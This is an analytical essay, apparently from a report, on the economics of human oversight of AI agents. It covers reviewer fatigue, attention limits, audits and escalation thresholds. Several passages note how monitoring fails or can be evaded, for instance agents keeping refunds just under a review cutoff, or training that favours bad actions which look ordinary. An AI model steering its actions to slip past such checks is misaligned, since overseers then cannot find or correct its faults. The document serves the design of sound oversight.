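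Tired reviewers still catch some problems, but extra review can also make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives an example in which one safety filter sends a person five risky actions to approve, while another sends 300, most of them harmless. By the end of the longer series, the person is clicking automatically and approves the malicious action. The paper relies on modelling, not experiments with people, so the point at which extra requests start to do harm remains unknown. But they do harm when few of them involve bad actions and they make the reviewer less attentive to the dangerous ones.

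Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include "oversight saturation" among the failures in groups of interacting agents that they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for an Australian government department. They describe oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. They stress that interactions between agents increasingly shape the system's behaviour, so a reviewer may have to follow several other agents to understand one agent's actions. This takes more time per case and leaves more room for error. If reviewers' judgment weakens before they run out of hours, as the experiments suggest, saturation can begin while a firm still appears to have enough staff.

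### Keeping reviewers able to find faults

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using AI agents weakens the vigilance, judgment and skill needed to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that invite scrutiny.

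Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and draw much of their evidence from other kinds of automation and AI use. For example, one study they cite measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. The claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them over the long term is plausible but still needs direct tests.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

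Some of their remedies change how reviewers make each decision. A reviewer might write down a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Agents could also present a finished unit of work for review as a whole, so that related actions appear together. Other remedies change the job itself, through breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody reviews work they benefit from approving. Most of these take time away from reviewing. If each reviewer at the example firm spent one day in ten doing the agents' work by hand to keep in practice, the average would fall from 600 reviews a day to 540. The firm would still catch more problems in total if the catch rate rose from 14.3% to more than 15.9%.

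The firm would need to measure the catch rate to know whether it had risen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues also thought their inserted mammograms could become a routine quality check. If the example firm planted 12 fake bad actions among its 600 cases each day, it would have 240 results after 20 working days. If reviewers truly caught one in seven, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate. The planted cases would take up 2% of the reviewers' time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also surveillance of employees, and that managers might use the scores to judge staff.

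Planted errors may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. They make faults less rare, which should in theory keep reviewers alert, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the rarity effect has persisted despite many attempts to reduce it. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. At the example firm, having two people review each action would halve the number of actions reviewed, to 300 a day.

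## Agency models with a principal who cannot read everything

The example firm's reviewers can read more cases or read each case more carefully, but they can't do both. The standard result in economics on what a principal should take into account ignores this choice, because it assumes that information takes no effort to use once someone has obtained it.

Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a contract should use any signal that adds information about the agent's effort beyond what the results reveal. Economists call this the informativeness principle. For example, a weather report helps an employer judge whether a sales representative's bad month was due to heavy snow or idleness, even though the representative can't influence the weather. Pay that allows for the weather exposes the representative to less risk, so the employer can get the same effort for a lower average wage.

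More exactly, let x be the result and y the extra signal, and suppose that effort is either low or high. The contract can ignore y only if the ratio

probability of (x, y) under low effort / probability of (x, y) under high effort

depends on x alone. In every other case, using y brings the principal some gain.

The principle doesn't set a lower limit on the size of that gain. An AI agent's log is full of weakly informative signals, such as how long a step took or how often the agent retried it, and by Holmström's rule every one of them belongs in the contract. But if a person has to spend time to use a signal, the principal should ignore it whenever the time costs more than the gain. ("Contract" has a loose meaning here. An AI agent earns no wage, but its owner still decides whether to keep, retrain or restrict it, and what to pay its supplier.)

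### How much detail is worth using

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, add the missing cost to the standard model. A principal wants high effort from a risk-averse employee whose work produces a body of performance data. The principal sorts the data into grades, attaches a wage to each grade, and tries to minimise

expected wages + μ × information in the grades

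where μ is the price of processing information. Li and Yang distinguish this from set-up cost, which pays for recording devices and similar equipment, and they take the set-up as given. The model therefore suits a firm that already has its logs and lacks the time to use them, although their main example is software that rates call-centre conversations, where processing uses computing power rather than people.

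The best way to grade the data depends on a single number for each piece, which is one minus the ratio above. Data with the same number belong in the same grade, because splitting them would take more processing without strengthening the incentive. Data with higher numbers go into better-paid grades.

In the paper's worked example, this number is spread evenly between −½ and ½, and the employee values a wage at its square root. If c is the employee's cost of effort, the expected wage bill is 27c² with two grades, 25c² with three, and 24c² with unlimited detail. Pass-or-fail grading therefore costs only 12.5% more in wages than unlimited detail. If a third grade costs more than 2c² to process, the principal should stop at two and discard data that Holmström's principle would keep. The exact figures would change with a different spread, but the principal would still use less information and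 pay more in wages as μ rises.

Rating two employees separately takes at least four categories, since each can pass or fail. Li and Yang show that if the cost of processing depends on the number of categories and is high enough, the principal does better with only two. The employees then share one result as a team or compete in a tournament. The example firm could judge each group of 200 agents by its combined losses from refunds. Its managers would have far less to read, but they wouldn't know which agent had issued the bad refunds.

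### Attention measured in bits

Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of rational inattention treats the principal as choosing what to learn because absorbing information takes effort or because the capacity to do so is limited. It measures attention by mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A report that always gives the correct result of the toss carries one bit, one that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and a random guess carries none.

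Rational inattention applies this measure, mutual information, to the facts and a person's decision about them. If a manager approves every action, the mutual information between the actions and the manager's decisions is zero, no matter how detailed the log is or how long the manager had it on screen.

The theory has two versions. In the capacity version, the principal maximises the payoff using at most K bits. In the cost version, the principal can use any number of bits and maximises the payoff minus a fixed cost per bit.

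Suppose that a principal has N agents (in this calculation N counts agents, not actions) and wants to estimate the loss that each one caused today. The losses are independent and normally distributed, each with variance σ², and the principal wants to make the sum of the remaining variances as small as possible. For a normal distribution, k bits of well-chosen information reduce the variance from σ² to σ² × 2^(−2k), so each bit leaves a quarter of what was there before. The first bit about an agent removes more uncertainty than the second, so the principal should spread the K bits evenly. Each agent gets K/N bits, and

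uncertainty left about each agent = σ² × 2^(−2K/N)

With K = 10, this gives:

| Agents | Bits per agent | Uncertainty left about each | Total removed | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6% | 4.7σ² | 0.3σ² |
| 20 | 0.5 | 50% | 10σ² | 10σ² |
| 100 | 0.1 | 87% | 12.9σ² | 87.1σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 13.8σ² | 986.2σ² |

A principal with more agents learns slightly more in total, but never more than about 13.9σ². The principal would need 200 bits instead of 10 to know each of 100 agents as well as each of five.

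This dilution comes from the fixed capacity. In the cost version, the principal buys bits about each agent until the next one costs more than it is worth, and she buys the same number per agent whether there are five agents or 1,000. Total spending on attention then grows in proportion to the number of agents, and her uncertainty about each one does not change. The capacity version therefore better describes a single manager responsible for everything, while the cost version better describes a firm that can hire more reviewers at the going wage.

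If some agents are more uncertain than others, the principal should ignore some of them. Suppose three agents have losses with variances of 16, 4 and 1, and the principal has two bits of attention to divide among them. The best policy gives 1.5 bits to the first agent, 0.5 to the second and none to the third. This reduces the first two variances to 2 each, so the remaining variances add up to 5, compared with about 8.3 under an equal split. In general, the principal reduces every variance above some threshold to that threshold and leaves the rest alone.

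This policy requires the principal to know the variances before looking. An agent that has been predictable for a year may become much less predictable after a software update, and a principal who has stopped monitoring it won't find out.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for AI agents. If 100 agents are copies of one model and share its faults, whatever the principal learns about one partly applies to the others. If all 100 losses were identical, the principal could use all ten bits on a single number and leave only about a millionth of the uncertainty. Most real groups of agents probably fall between independence and identical losses, because the copies share a model but work on different tasks.

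### What a count of bits leaves out

Measuring oversight in bits also understates the work involved. At the example firm, one action in 1,000 is bad, so a correct verdict on a single action carries about 0.0114 bits. The verdicts on a day's 50,000 actions carry about 570 bits, roughly the storage needed for 71 letters of plain text, but reviewers would need 2,500 hours to produce them.

The gap arises because mutual information measures the information in the answer, not the reading needed to reach it. In one interpretation Li and Yang give, a signal's entropy, the uncertainty it resolves, is roughly the average number of steps needed to find the right category. With well-chosen yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a bad action in this batch of 700?", about 570 answers might be enough to find all the bad actions, but a person would have to read the batch to answer that question.

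A reviewer's capacity in bits also depends on the cases reviewed. If the verdict is correct, three minutes spent on a randomly chosen action yield 0.0114 bits, while three minutes spent on an action with an even chance of being bad yield a full bit, almost 88 times as much. The 600 daily reviews therefore yield about seven bits if the firm picks cases at random, and could yield up to 600 if every case had an even chance of being bad. This means K cannot be a fixed property of the reviewers, although the dilution formula assumes it is. The formula is a good guide to how limited knowledge spreads over many agents, but a firm planning its staffing has to count hours. Models of costly state verification, in which a principal pays a set price to learn the truth about one case, come closer to doing that.

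### When a manager ignores some of the evidence

Agents may change their behavior if the principal attends to less. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) studied this with computer simulations, because the mathematics soon becomes intractable with several agents and repeated decisions. A simulated manager learned by trial and error to set pay. Its reward was profit minus a penalty for each bit of information it used, as in the cost version of Sims's theory.

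In a model with one employee and one decision, the manager chose how pay should depend on output. As attention became more expensive, pay varied less with output and profit fell. The employee was sometimes better off, because a manager who can't set pay precisely may pay more than necessary.

The second experiment had four employees of differing ability, which the manager couldn't observe. An employee's output was

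hours × (ability + effort)

The manager could see hours and total output for free, but had to pay to see each person's output or effort. The manager watched individuals most closely at the start, because their ability didn't change and what it learned early stayed useful. When individual output was expensive to observe, the manager raised the average wage and narrowed the pay gap between employees of different ability. Profit fell, and employees gained on average, though the most able lost.

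The opposite happened when effort was hard to observe. Less able employees worked harder so that their output would look like the result of ability, and the more able worked harder to stay ahead. The manager got this extra output almost for free because wages hardly changed. Mu and colleagues point out that the manager would benefit from deliberately ignoring effort, but has a reason to look at it every time a decision comes up.

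Inattention can thus help a principal when agents respond by doing more useful work. This result assumes that employees want wages and dislike effort, and that extra effort always produces real output. If agents could raise measured output without creating value, a risk identified in the literature on multitask incentives, a principal who didn't look at how they worked would pay for worthless output.

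### How many agents to run

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, lets the principal choose the size of the team as well as the rewards. The principal observes only a noisy measure of the team's total effort. The variance of the noise is AN^γσ², where N is the number of agents, σ² reflects how hard performance is to measure, and A and γ are constants, with γ greater than 1. The noise therefore grows faster than the team. Ray also assumes that the agents respond to rewards and dislike variation in them, for example because a very low payment could use up an agent's computing budget. If r is the strength of that dislike and c the cost of an agent's effort, the best team size is

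N = [1 / ((γ − 1) × A × r × c × σ²)]^(1/γ)

If γ is 2, doubling σ² reduces the best team size by about 29% but doesn't change the best reward per unit of measured output. A principal who finds performance harder to measure should therefore run fewer agents and leave the incentives as they are. With other forms of noise growth, the incentives do change, but by less than they would if the team size were fixed.

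Ray then adds a supervisor who can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. If γ is again 2 and the supervisor's cost per unit of monitoring doubles, the best team is half as large. But this supervisor is itself an AI agent that responds to incentives, and it can always add more monitoring at the same unit cost, which a person with six hours a day can't do. If the amount of monitoring were fixed, the first formula would still apply, with σ² divided by that amount. Doubling the monitoring would then increase the best team size by only about 41%.

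The result depends on the assumption that noise grows faster than the team. Ray defends this assumption by pointing to coordination and communication problems among agents that adapt independently. If the agents worked on separate tasks and made independent errors, the variance would grow only in proportion to their number, and the basic model would give no upper limit on team size. The result therefore applies better to agents that work together on one project than to 1,000 agents that each handle their own customers.

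### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one firm to a whole economy. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback delay / reviewer's experience

The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was good. It may be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for an investment in a start-up. A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage of a person who could do it. The firm can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget for the task. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

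Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour, has an experience score of 1, and checks a task with a two-hour feedback delay. Verification costs $120, which exceeds a budget of $100. A reviewer with an experience score of 2 who earned $90 an hour would lower the cost to $90. But if that reviewer earned $150 an hour, the cost would be $150, more than with the less experienced reviewer.

As computing power grows, the cost of automating any task falls towards zero, but the cost of verification does not. Automated tasks that people cannot afford to check therefore go unverified. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often run these tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of any damage.

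They also expect automation to make checking more expensive. Reviewers gain experience by doing the work, and agents take over the tasks juniors used to practise on. In the simplest version of the model, halving practice time eventually halves people's experience, which doubles the cost to verify at a given wage. Reviewers' corrections also become training data, which can help automate more of the work. Practice on simulated cases can slow the loss of experience, and better monitoring tools can shorten the feedback delay. Having one AI system check another reduces the measured cost, though both may miss the same errors.

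The paper derives these results from assumed cost curves, and its treatment of delay is open to question because a wrong payment that surfaces after a year doesn't take a reviewer a year to check. Catalini and colleagues reply that the person who approved the payment remains liable for the whole period, but being liable for a year is very different from spending a year on the work.

### Whether time or understanding runs out first

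Catalini and colleagues also argue that throughput limits oversight. A principal may be able to judge one agent's output, but they describe judging a hundred agents at once as "a throughput constraint, not a cognitive one".

Their formulas don't support this very well. The cost to verify doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the number of agents doubles while the verifiable share stays the same, verified work doubles in the model without any more hours of review. Human time does enter their account of production, so each additional agent adds less to output, and they allow that a shortage of experts could raise reviewers' wages. But the core model has no queue of unread cases. The formula does include comprehension, as the reviewer's experience. They also accept that no budget would make some tasks verifiable, because the feedback is too slow or the work is too complex for people to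 follow.

The number of faults found is n × p × c, where throughput sets the number of actions examined (n) and comprehension helps determine the catch rate (c). Ten times as many equally good reviewers would find about ten times as many faults of the kinds they recognise, but none of a kind that no reviewer recognises. Poor comprehension also reduces throughput, because reviewers take longer over cases they struggle to understand.

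A firm could test whether reviewers are limited more by time or by their ability to judge the work by planting faults and giving some reviewers three minutes per case and others as long as they want. If the extra time raised the catch rate from one in seven to six in seven, the reviewers had mostly been short of time. If the rate hardly rose, they would need more expertise or work that was easier to check. Time is probably the main limit for routine refunds. It is less likely to be the main limit for an agent's 12-hour programming task, where the person who has to approve the work may be unable to judge even a single result.

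### Agency cost when recording is free

Suppose that recording costs the example firm nothing, reviewers earn $60 an hour, and each bad action does $100 of harm unless a reviewer stops it. The reviewers choose 600 actions at random and recognise every bad one among them. If the firm doubles its agents and keeps the same five reviewers, its daily costs, before any bonding, change as follows:

| | 50,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
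|---|---|---|
| Recording | $0 | $0 |
| Reviewers' time | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Residual loss | $4,940 | $9,940 |
| Total | $6,740 | $11,740 |
| Total per action | 13.5 cents | 11.7 cents |

Monitoring expenditure stays the same, so the firm's accounts show that overseeing each action now costs half as much. The residual loss doubles, but much of it may not appear in the accounts because nobody has noticed the bad actions. Expansion may still be profitable, since the firm also gets twice as much work done.

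Bonding expenditure probably rises, because a firm that can't check its agents has more reason to ask their supplier for tests, warranties or insurance. Tests before release don't take up the firm's reviewers' time, but a warranty does, because the firm has to notice a loss and trace it to the agent before it can claim.

With these figures, hiring more reviewers to check random cases would waste money. A three-minute review costs $3 and prevents 10 cents of harm on average, so it pays for itself only if a bad action does at least $3,000 of damage. If reviewers catch one bad action in seven, that threshold rises to $21,000. A single discovery may be worth more than the harm it prevents, because it can reveal a fault that hundreds of copies share. Leaving that aside, a perfect review of an action that could do $100 of harm is worth its cost only if the action has at least a 3% chance of being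 bad, which is 30 times the firm's average.

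## Random and risk-targeted audits

An average action at the example firm is so unlikely to be bad that reviewing it isn't worthwhile, so the value of review depends heavily on how the firm picks the 600 actions its reviewers examine each day. The firm can pick them by chance (a random audit) or pick those that a score or rule marks as most likely to be bad or most harmful (a risk-targeted audit).

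Which method is better depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit can deter misbehavior, find bad actions so that someone can correct them, and estimate how many there are. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so it can work even when auditors find nothing. To find bad actions, reviewers should look where they are most common. A reliable estimate needs a sample that represents all actions, including those nobody suspects.

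### How likely a check has to be

Economists use the term costly state verification for situations where one party knows what happened and the other can find out only at a cost. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money for a project whose return the investor can't see without an audit. The two agree in advance on the conditions for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm owes a set sum, and the investor audits whenever the firm reports that the project did too badly for it to pay, but not otherwise.

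Townsend then showed that checking only some of the low reports can be better. Suppose that a borrower earns either 200 or 100, and owes 90 in the first case and 40 in the second. A borrower who earned 200 keeps 110 by reporting honestly. By reporting 100, the borrower keeps 160 if the lender doesn't check and nothing if it does. For a borrower who cares only about the average outcome, lying is worse than honesty once the chance of a check exceeds 31.25%. The lender can therefore leave more than two-thirds of the low reports unchecked.

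The general condition for deterrence is

audit probability × penalty > gain

The gain is what someone keeps by misbehaving undetected, and the penalty is everything they lose if an audit catches them, including the gain. In the loan example, the lie would save 50, which is 31.25% of 160.

With 600 random reviews, the example firm's audit probability is 1.2%, so the penalty must exceed 83 times the gain. An employee who could pocket $100 would have to risk losing more than $8,300. If reviewers recognise only one in seven of the bad actions they examine, the penalty must exceed 583 times the gain.

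The condition suggests that very few checks are needed if penalties are enormous, an idea often associated with the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, rule this out by assuming that nobody can lose more than they own. They find that the best schemes still typically use random audits, with a higher probability for people who report less wealth, and return some money to people whose audits show they were honest. Border and Sobel assume that people are indifferent to risk. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) allowed for people who dislike risk, and also concluded that a principal should usually audit some reports at random and reward those who prove truthful.

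Auditing by a cutoff can cost less than auditing at random. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that when taxes and fines are fixed sums, the least expensive way to get honest reports is to audit everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody above it. The case for random audits therefore depends partly on how freely the principal can vary payments and penalties.

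Border and Sobel also assume that the principal will carry out the audits it promises. This may be difficult because, if the scheme works, everyone is honest and the principal knows in advance that the audits will find nothing. At the example firm, a manager looking for savings could cite months of clean audits as a reason to stop them, even though the prospect of being audited may be why everyone was honest.

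### When to announce where the checks will be

A firm whose audit probability is too low to deter anyone can concentrate its checks and say where they will be. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains the reasoning with police and speeding drivers. In the simplest case, every driver gains the same amount from speeding. If the police patrol at random, the expected fine either exceeds that gain on every road, and nobody speeds, or falls short on every road, and everybody does. When it falls short, the police do better to announce which roads they are watching, because drivers will at least slow down there. Announced, concentrated checks therefore beat random ones when

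coverage × penalty < gain

Lazear applies this to school exams. Pupils who find learning hard need to know exactly what the exam will cover, because they won't study if the questions could be on anything.

Suppose the penalty for misconduct at the example firm is 50 times the gain, so checks deter people only if the chance of being checked is above 2%. If the firm spreads its 600 reviews randomly over all 50,000 actions, the chance is 1.2%, which deters nobody. If it announces that it will draw all its checks from 29,000 of those actions, the chance for those actions rises to 2.07%, which is enough. The other 21,000 actions go unchecked, but this loses no deterrence because the random checks weren't deterring anyone.

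The firm could also rotate the concentrated checks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional periods of heavy policing can be part of a strategy that minimises crime. In practice, some people gain more from misconduct than others, so thin random checks still deter some of them, and the choice between concentrating checks and spreading them thinly is less stark than in the simplest case. Announcing the concentrated checks also shows where misconduct is safe, so the firm should announce them for the work where misconduct would do the most harm.

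### What happened when governments increased audits

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. In randomly chosen subdistricts containing 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting. To measure theft, Olken compared what each village said it had spent with an estimate of what its road had cost to build. For that estimate, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to work out how much sand, rock and gravel had been used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages.

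On average, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The reduction was eight or nine percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but 4.8 points in one that compares only similar groups of villages. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected, since villages already audited during construction did about as well as those whose only audit was still to come when the engineers measured the road.

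Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when the audit probability rose from 4% to 100%, because officials who were certain to be audited were not certain to be punished. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural failures, such as missing receipts, that wouldn't prove theft in court. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose, with missing spending falling to an estimated 6%. Officials facing audits also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Olken still judged the audits worth their cost.

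Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit made later legal action 20% more likely. An additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where mayors were more likely to hear about it. The Inter-American Development Bank reports a 12.7% reduction for municipalities whose mayors went through several audits in one term.

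The 8% captures only part of the Brazilian programme's effect. Both groups of municipalities faced the same chance of a future audit, so the comparison measures only what changes after a municipality has been audited. Avis and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the Brazilian audit office told 120 municipalities that it would choose 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing with signs of waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

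Going through an audit can also make people more likely to cheat. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) review theories of how tax audits change what people do afterwards and find no clear prediction. A taxpayer who has just paid a large bill may try to win the money back by cheating the following year. If an auditor overlooks an obvious fault, the taxpayer may conclude that the tax authority is bad at detecting evasion and that there is little to fear.

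### What can replace penalties for an AI agent

The evidence from Indonesia and Brazil is about people who stand to lose money, reputation or office. Kolt points out that penalties have little effect on an AI agent, so the threat of an audit may not deter it. Some of an agent's bad actions are mistakes, and Avis and colleagues found no evidence that the Brazilian audits reduced mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. Audits can still deter the people around the agent, such as an employee who writes its instructions or a supplier who could lose the contract.

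The firm can reverse an agent's bad action, correct the agent's instructions, have it retrained, or withdraw a permission such as the right to issue refunds above $200. These steps usually depend on someone first finding a fault, so with AI agents the firm benefits more from finding faults and less from the threat of a check. Finding one fault can also allow the firm to correct every copy of the agent. If all 50 daily bad actions came from one shared fault, reviewers checking 600 random actions a day would find an example in about two working days on average.

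### Finding bad actions and counting them

Targeting greatly increases the number of faults that reviewers find. Suppose that a risk score flags 1,000 of the example firm's 50,000 daily actions, that 30 of the 50 bad actions are among them, and that reviewers recognise every bad action they examine. If they review 600 actions a day, they find on average 0.6 bad ones when they draw at random from all 50,000, and 18 when they draw from the flagged actions.

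If each bad action does $100 of harm, finding 18 prevents $1,800 of harm, which is what the reviewers cost. This assumes the firm can still undo the harm when reviewers find it. The other 32 bad actions get through, 12 because reviewers run out of time for flagged cases and 20 because the score didn't flag them.

Random reviews are much better for estimating the total, though even they give a rough answer at first. If a share r of all actions is bad, the chance of finding none in 600 random reviews is

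(1 − r)^600

The chance that a day's reviews find no bad actions falls to 5% when the rate of bad actions, r, is about 0.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a day without discoveries is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.5%, or 250 bad actions a day. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of reviews. The example firm, with its 50 bad actions a day, would find nothing on 55% of days, so its managers can infer very little from one such day.

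The estimate improves as reviews accumulate. After 20 working days, the firm would have done 12,000 random reviews and found, on average, 12 bad actions. From those 12, it could estimate that 50 bad actions occur a day, with a 95% range of roughly 26 to 87, provided the underlying rate had stayed the same. Missed bad actions make the estimate too low. If reviewers recognise only one bad action in seven, a day in which they find none is consistent with a rate of up to about 3.5%.

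Targeted reviews can't provide this estimate without correction. Eighteen bad actions in 600 flagged cases is a rate of 3%, and applying that rate to all 50,000 actions would give 1,500 bad actions a day, 30 times the true number. The firm can apply the 3% to the 1,000 flagged actions and correctly conclude that about 30 of them are bad, but it has learned nothing about the other 49,000. Di Porto and co-authors estimated tax evasion in Italy from non-random audits alone by modelling enforcement as a strategic game. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the model's assumptions about unaudited cases.

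### How targeting fails

People can learn a predictable rule and avoid it. If the firm reviews every refund of $500 or more, a dishonest employee can have an agent issue refunds of $490. The Indonesian officials who hired more relatives may have done something similar, although Olken notes that they could have had honest reasons. An agent could also learn to avoid the rule without anyone intending it. If developers retrain agents to set off fewer flags, the training may favour bad actions that look ordinary over good actions.

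Risk scores also go out of date. Suppose a software update changes which mistakes the agents make, and only 10 of the 50 daily bad actions now fall among the 1,000 flagged. Reviewers then find six a day instead of 18. A manager who sees only how many bad actions were found might think the agents had improved by two-thirds, when they are doing as much harm as before.

A risk score built from past cases is likely to miss a kind of fault that nobody has seen. Targeted reviews don't correct this, because they cover only the actions the score already flags and so give the firm no examples from which to learn what the score misses.

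Paying reviewers a bonus for each bad action they find can add to these problems. They will look where faults are easiest to find, which may not be where a check would deter the most people or reveal the most about the system. Di Porto and co-authors calculate the loss when a tax authority leaves enforcement decisions to its auditors instead of committing to a policy in advance.

### Combining the two

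The example firm can use most of its reviews on flagged actions and the rest on a random sample of unflagged ones. To compare splits, suppose a new fault causes 200 additional bad actions a day, none of which the score flags. The third column below gives the average number of bad actions found per day before the fault appears. The last column gives the average number of working days until a reviewer finds a bad action caused by the fault.

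| Flagged actions reviewed | Random unflagged actions reviewed | Bad actions found on a normal day | Days until the new fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 18.0 | Never, through reviews |
| 575 | 25 | 17.3 | 10 |
| 500 | 100 | 15.0 | 3 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The best split depends on how often new faults appear. If the firm moves from 25 random reviews a day to 100, it makes about 2.2 fewer discoveries a day, a loss of about $220 at $100 each. When the new fault appears, the firm discovers it about seven working days sooner and avoids roughly $146,000 of harm. The extra random reviews pay for themselves if a fault of this size appears more often than about once every 650 working days. If customers would complain about the fault on the first day, the random reviews are worth much less.

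The split also lets the firm estimate the total number of bad actions, because it knows each action's chance of selection. With 500 flagged and 100 unflagged reviews, each bad action found among the flagged cases counts as two, since reviewers examined half of those cases, and each one found among the unflagged cases counts as 490. On average this gives 30 + 20, the correct total of 50. A single day's estimate is almost useless, since one unflagged discovery adds 490 to it and most days have none. Averaged over 20 working days, one such discovery still adds about 25 to the daily estimate, so the firm would need several months of reviews to get a steady figure for the unflagged actions.

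The US Internal Revenue Service has used a similar combination. It selects many returns for audit by a risk score, but it has also audited random samples to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the score.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) gives some theoretical support for mixing rules with chance. In its model, the principal, like the example firm, can carry out only a fixed number of audits. Each agent, such as a company seeking permits to emit carbon, wants as large an allocation as possible, and only the agent knows how much it should have. In the best scheme, anyone who requests less than a cutoff receives the cutoff amount without an audit. Those who request more enter a pool for random audits, and larger requests are more likely to be audited. Audited agents get the full amount they requested if they were honest and nothing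 if they lied. Agents in the pool who are not audited get less than they asked for.

The example firm could set spending limits for its agents in this way. Any department could get a limit of $200 per payment for its agents without a check, but a department that requested $5,000 would have to justify it if the lottery selected its request. The scheme discourages departments from exaggerating what they need, so it relies on them caring about the result. It wouldn't reveal a new kind of mistake in payments below $200, so the firm would still need to review a random sample of the payments themselves.

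## Escalation: deciding which cases reach a person

Most audits cover actions that agents have already taken. The example firm can also make its agents stop before certain actions and wait for a person to decide, while everything else goes ahead. It then has to choose an escalation threshold, the level of risk or uncertainty above which a case goes to a person.

### Management by exception

In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1903) complained of company heads "swamped" by paperwork, who initial or stamp every item and believe that this keeps them in close touch with the business. He instead recommended what he called the exception principle. An assistant should go through condensed reports that allow comparison and point out every departure from past averages or standards, and the manager should receive only these reports. The manager can then see in a few minutes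 how the business is doing, and has time left to consider broader policy and study the people under him.

Taylor wanted the manager's assistant to point out especially good results as well as especially bad ones. This also makes sense for AI agents, because an agent that suddenly closes twice as many complaints may have found a better method or may be closing them without resolving them. He also wanted the reports to cover every part of the business, so that the manager could see what was normal. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases lacks that background.

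Taylor's manager saves time because the assistant does the reading. With AI agents, a fixed rule, a risk score or the agent itself replaces the assistant, and the manager depends on how well it separates routine cases from exceptions.

### Where to set the threshold

A case should go to a person when the loss that a review would avert, on average, is greater than the value of the time it takes:

p × c × L > m × v

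Here p is the chance that the action is bad, c is the catch rate, L is the harm that stopping the action would prevent, m is the number of minutes a review takes, and v is the value of a reviewer's minute. If v is the example firm's wage of $1 a minute, the rule gives the 3% threshold calculated earlier for an action that could do $100 of harm.

The rule ranks cases by the loss averted per minute of review, which can produce a different order from ranking them by probability of harm. A ten-minute review of an action with a 5% chance of doing $1,000 of harm averts $5 a minute on average. A three-minute review of an action with a 50% chance of doing $20 of harm averts $3.33 a minute.

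When reviewers have more worthwhile cases than time, a minute is worth more than the wage, because spending it on one case means giving up another. Suppose a risk score finds 200 actions a day with a 10% chance of being bad and 400 with a 4% chance, and the rest carry almost no risk. Each bad action does $100 of harm. If the firm adds agents but keeps its five reviewers, the threshold has to rise:

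| Agents | Cases at 10% | Cases at 4% | Cases reviewed | Value of a minute | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 400 | All 600 | $1.00 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 800 | 400 at 10%, 200 at 4% | $1.33 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 600 at 10% | $3.33 | 10% |

With 4,000 agents, the firm lets through 1,600 cases a day that are worth reviewing, since each review would cost $3 and avert $4 of harm on average. When a reviewer's minute is worth more than the wage, that is a sign the firm should hire more reviewers. With 20 reviewers, it could examine all 2,400 risky cases and keep the threshold at 3%. The threshold has to rise with volume only if hiring doesn't keep up.

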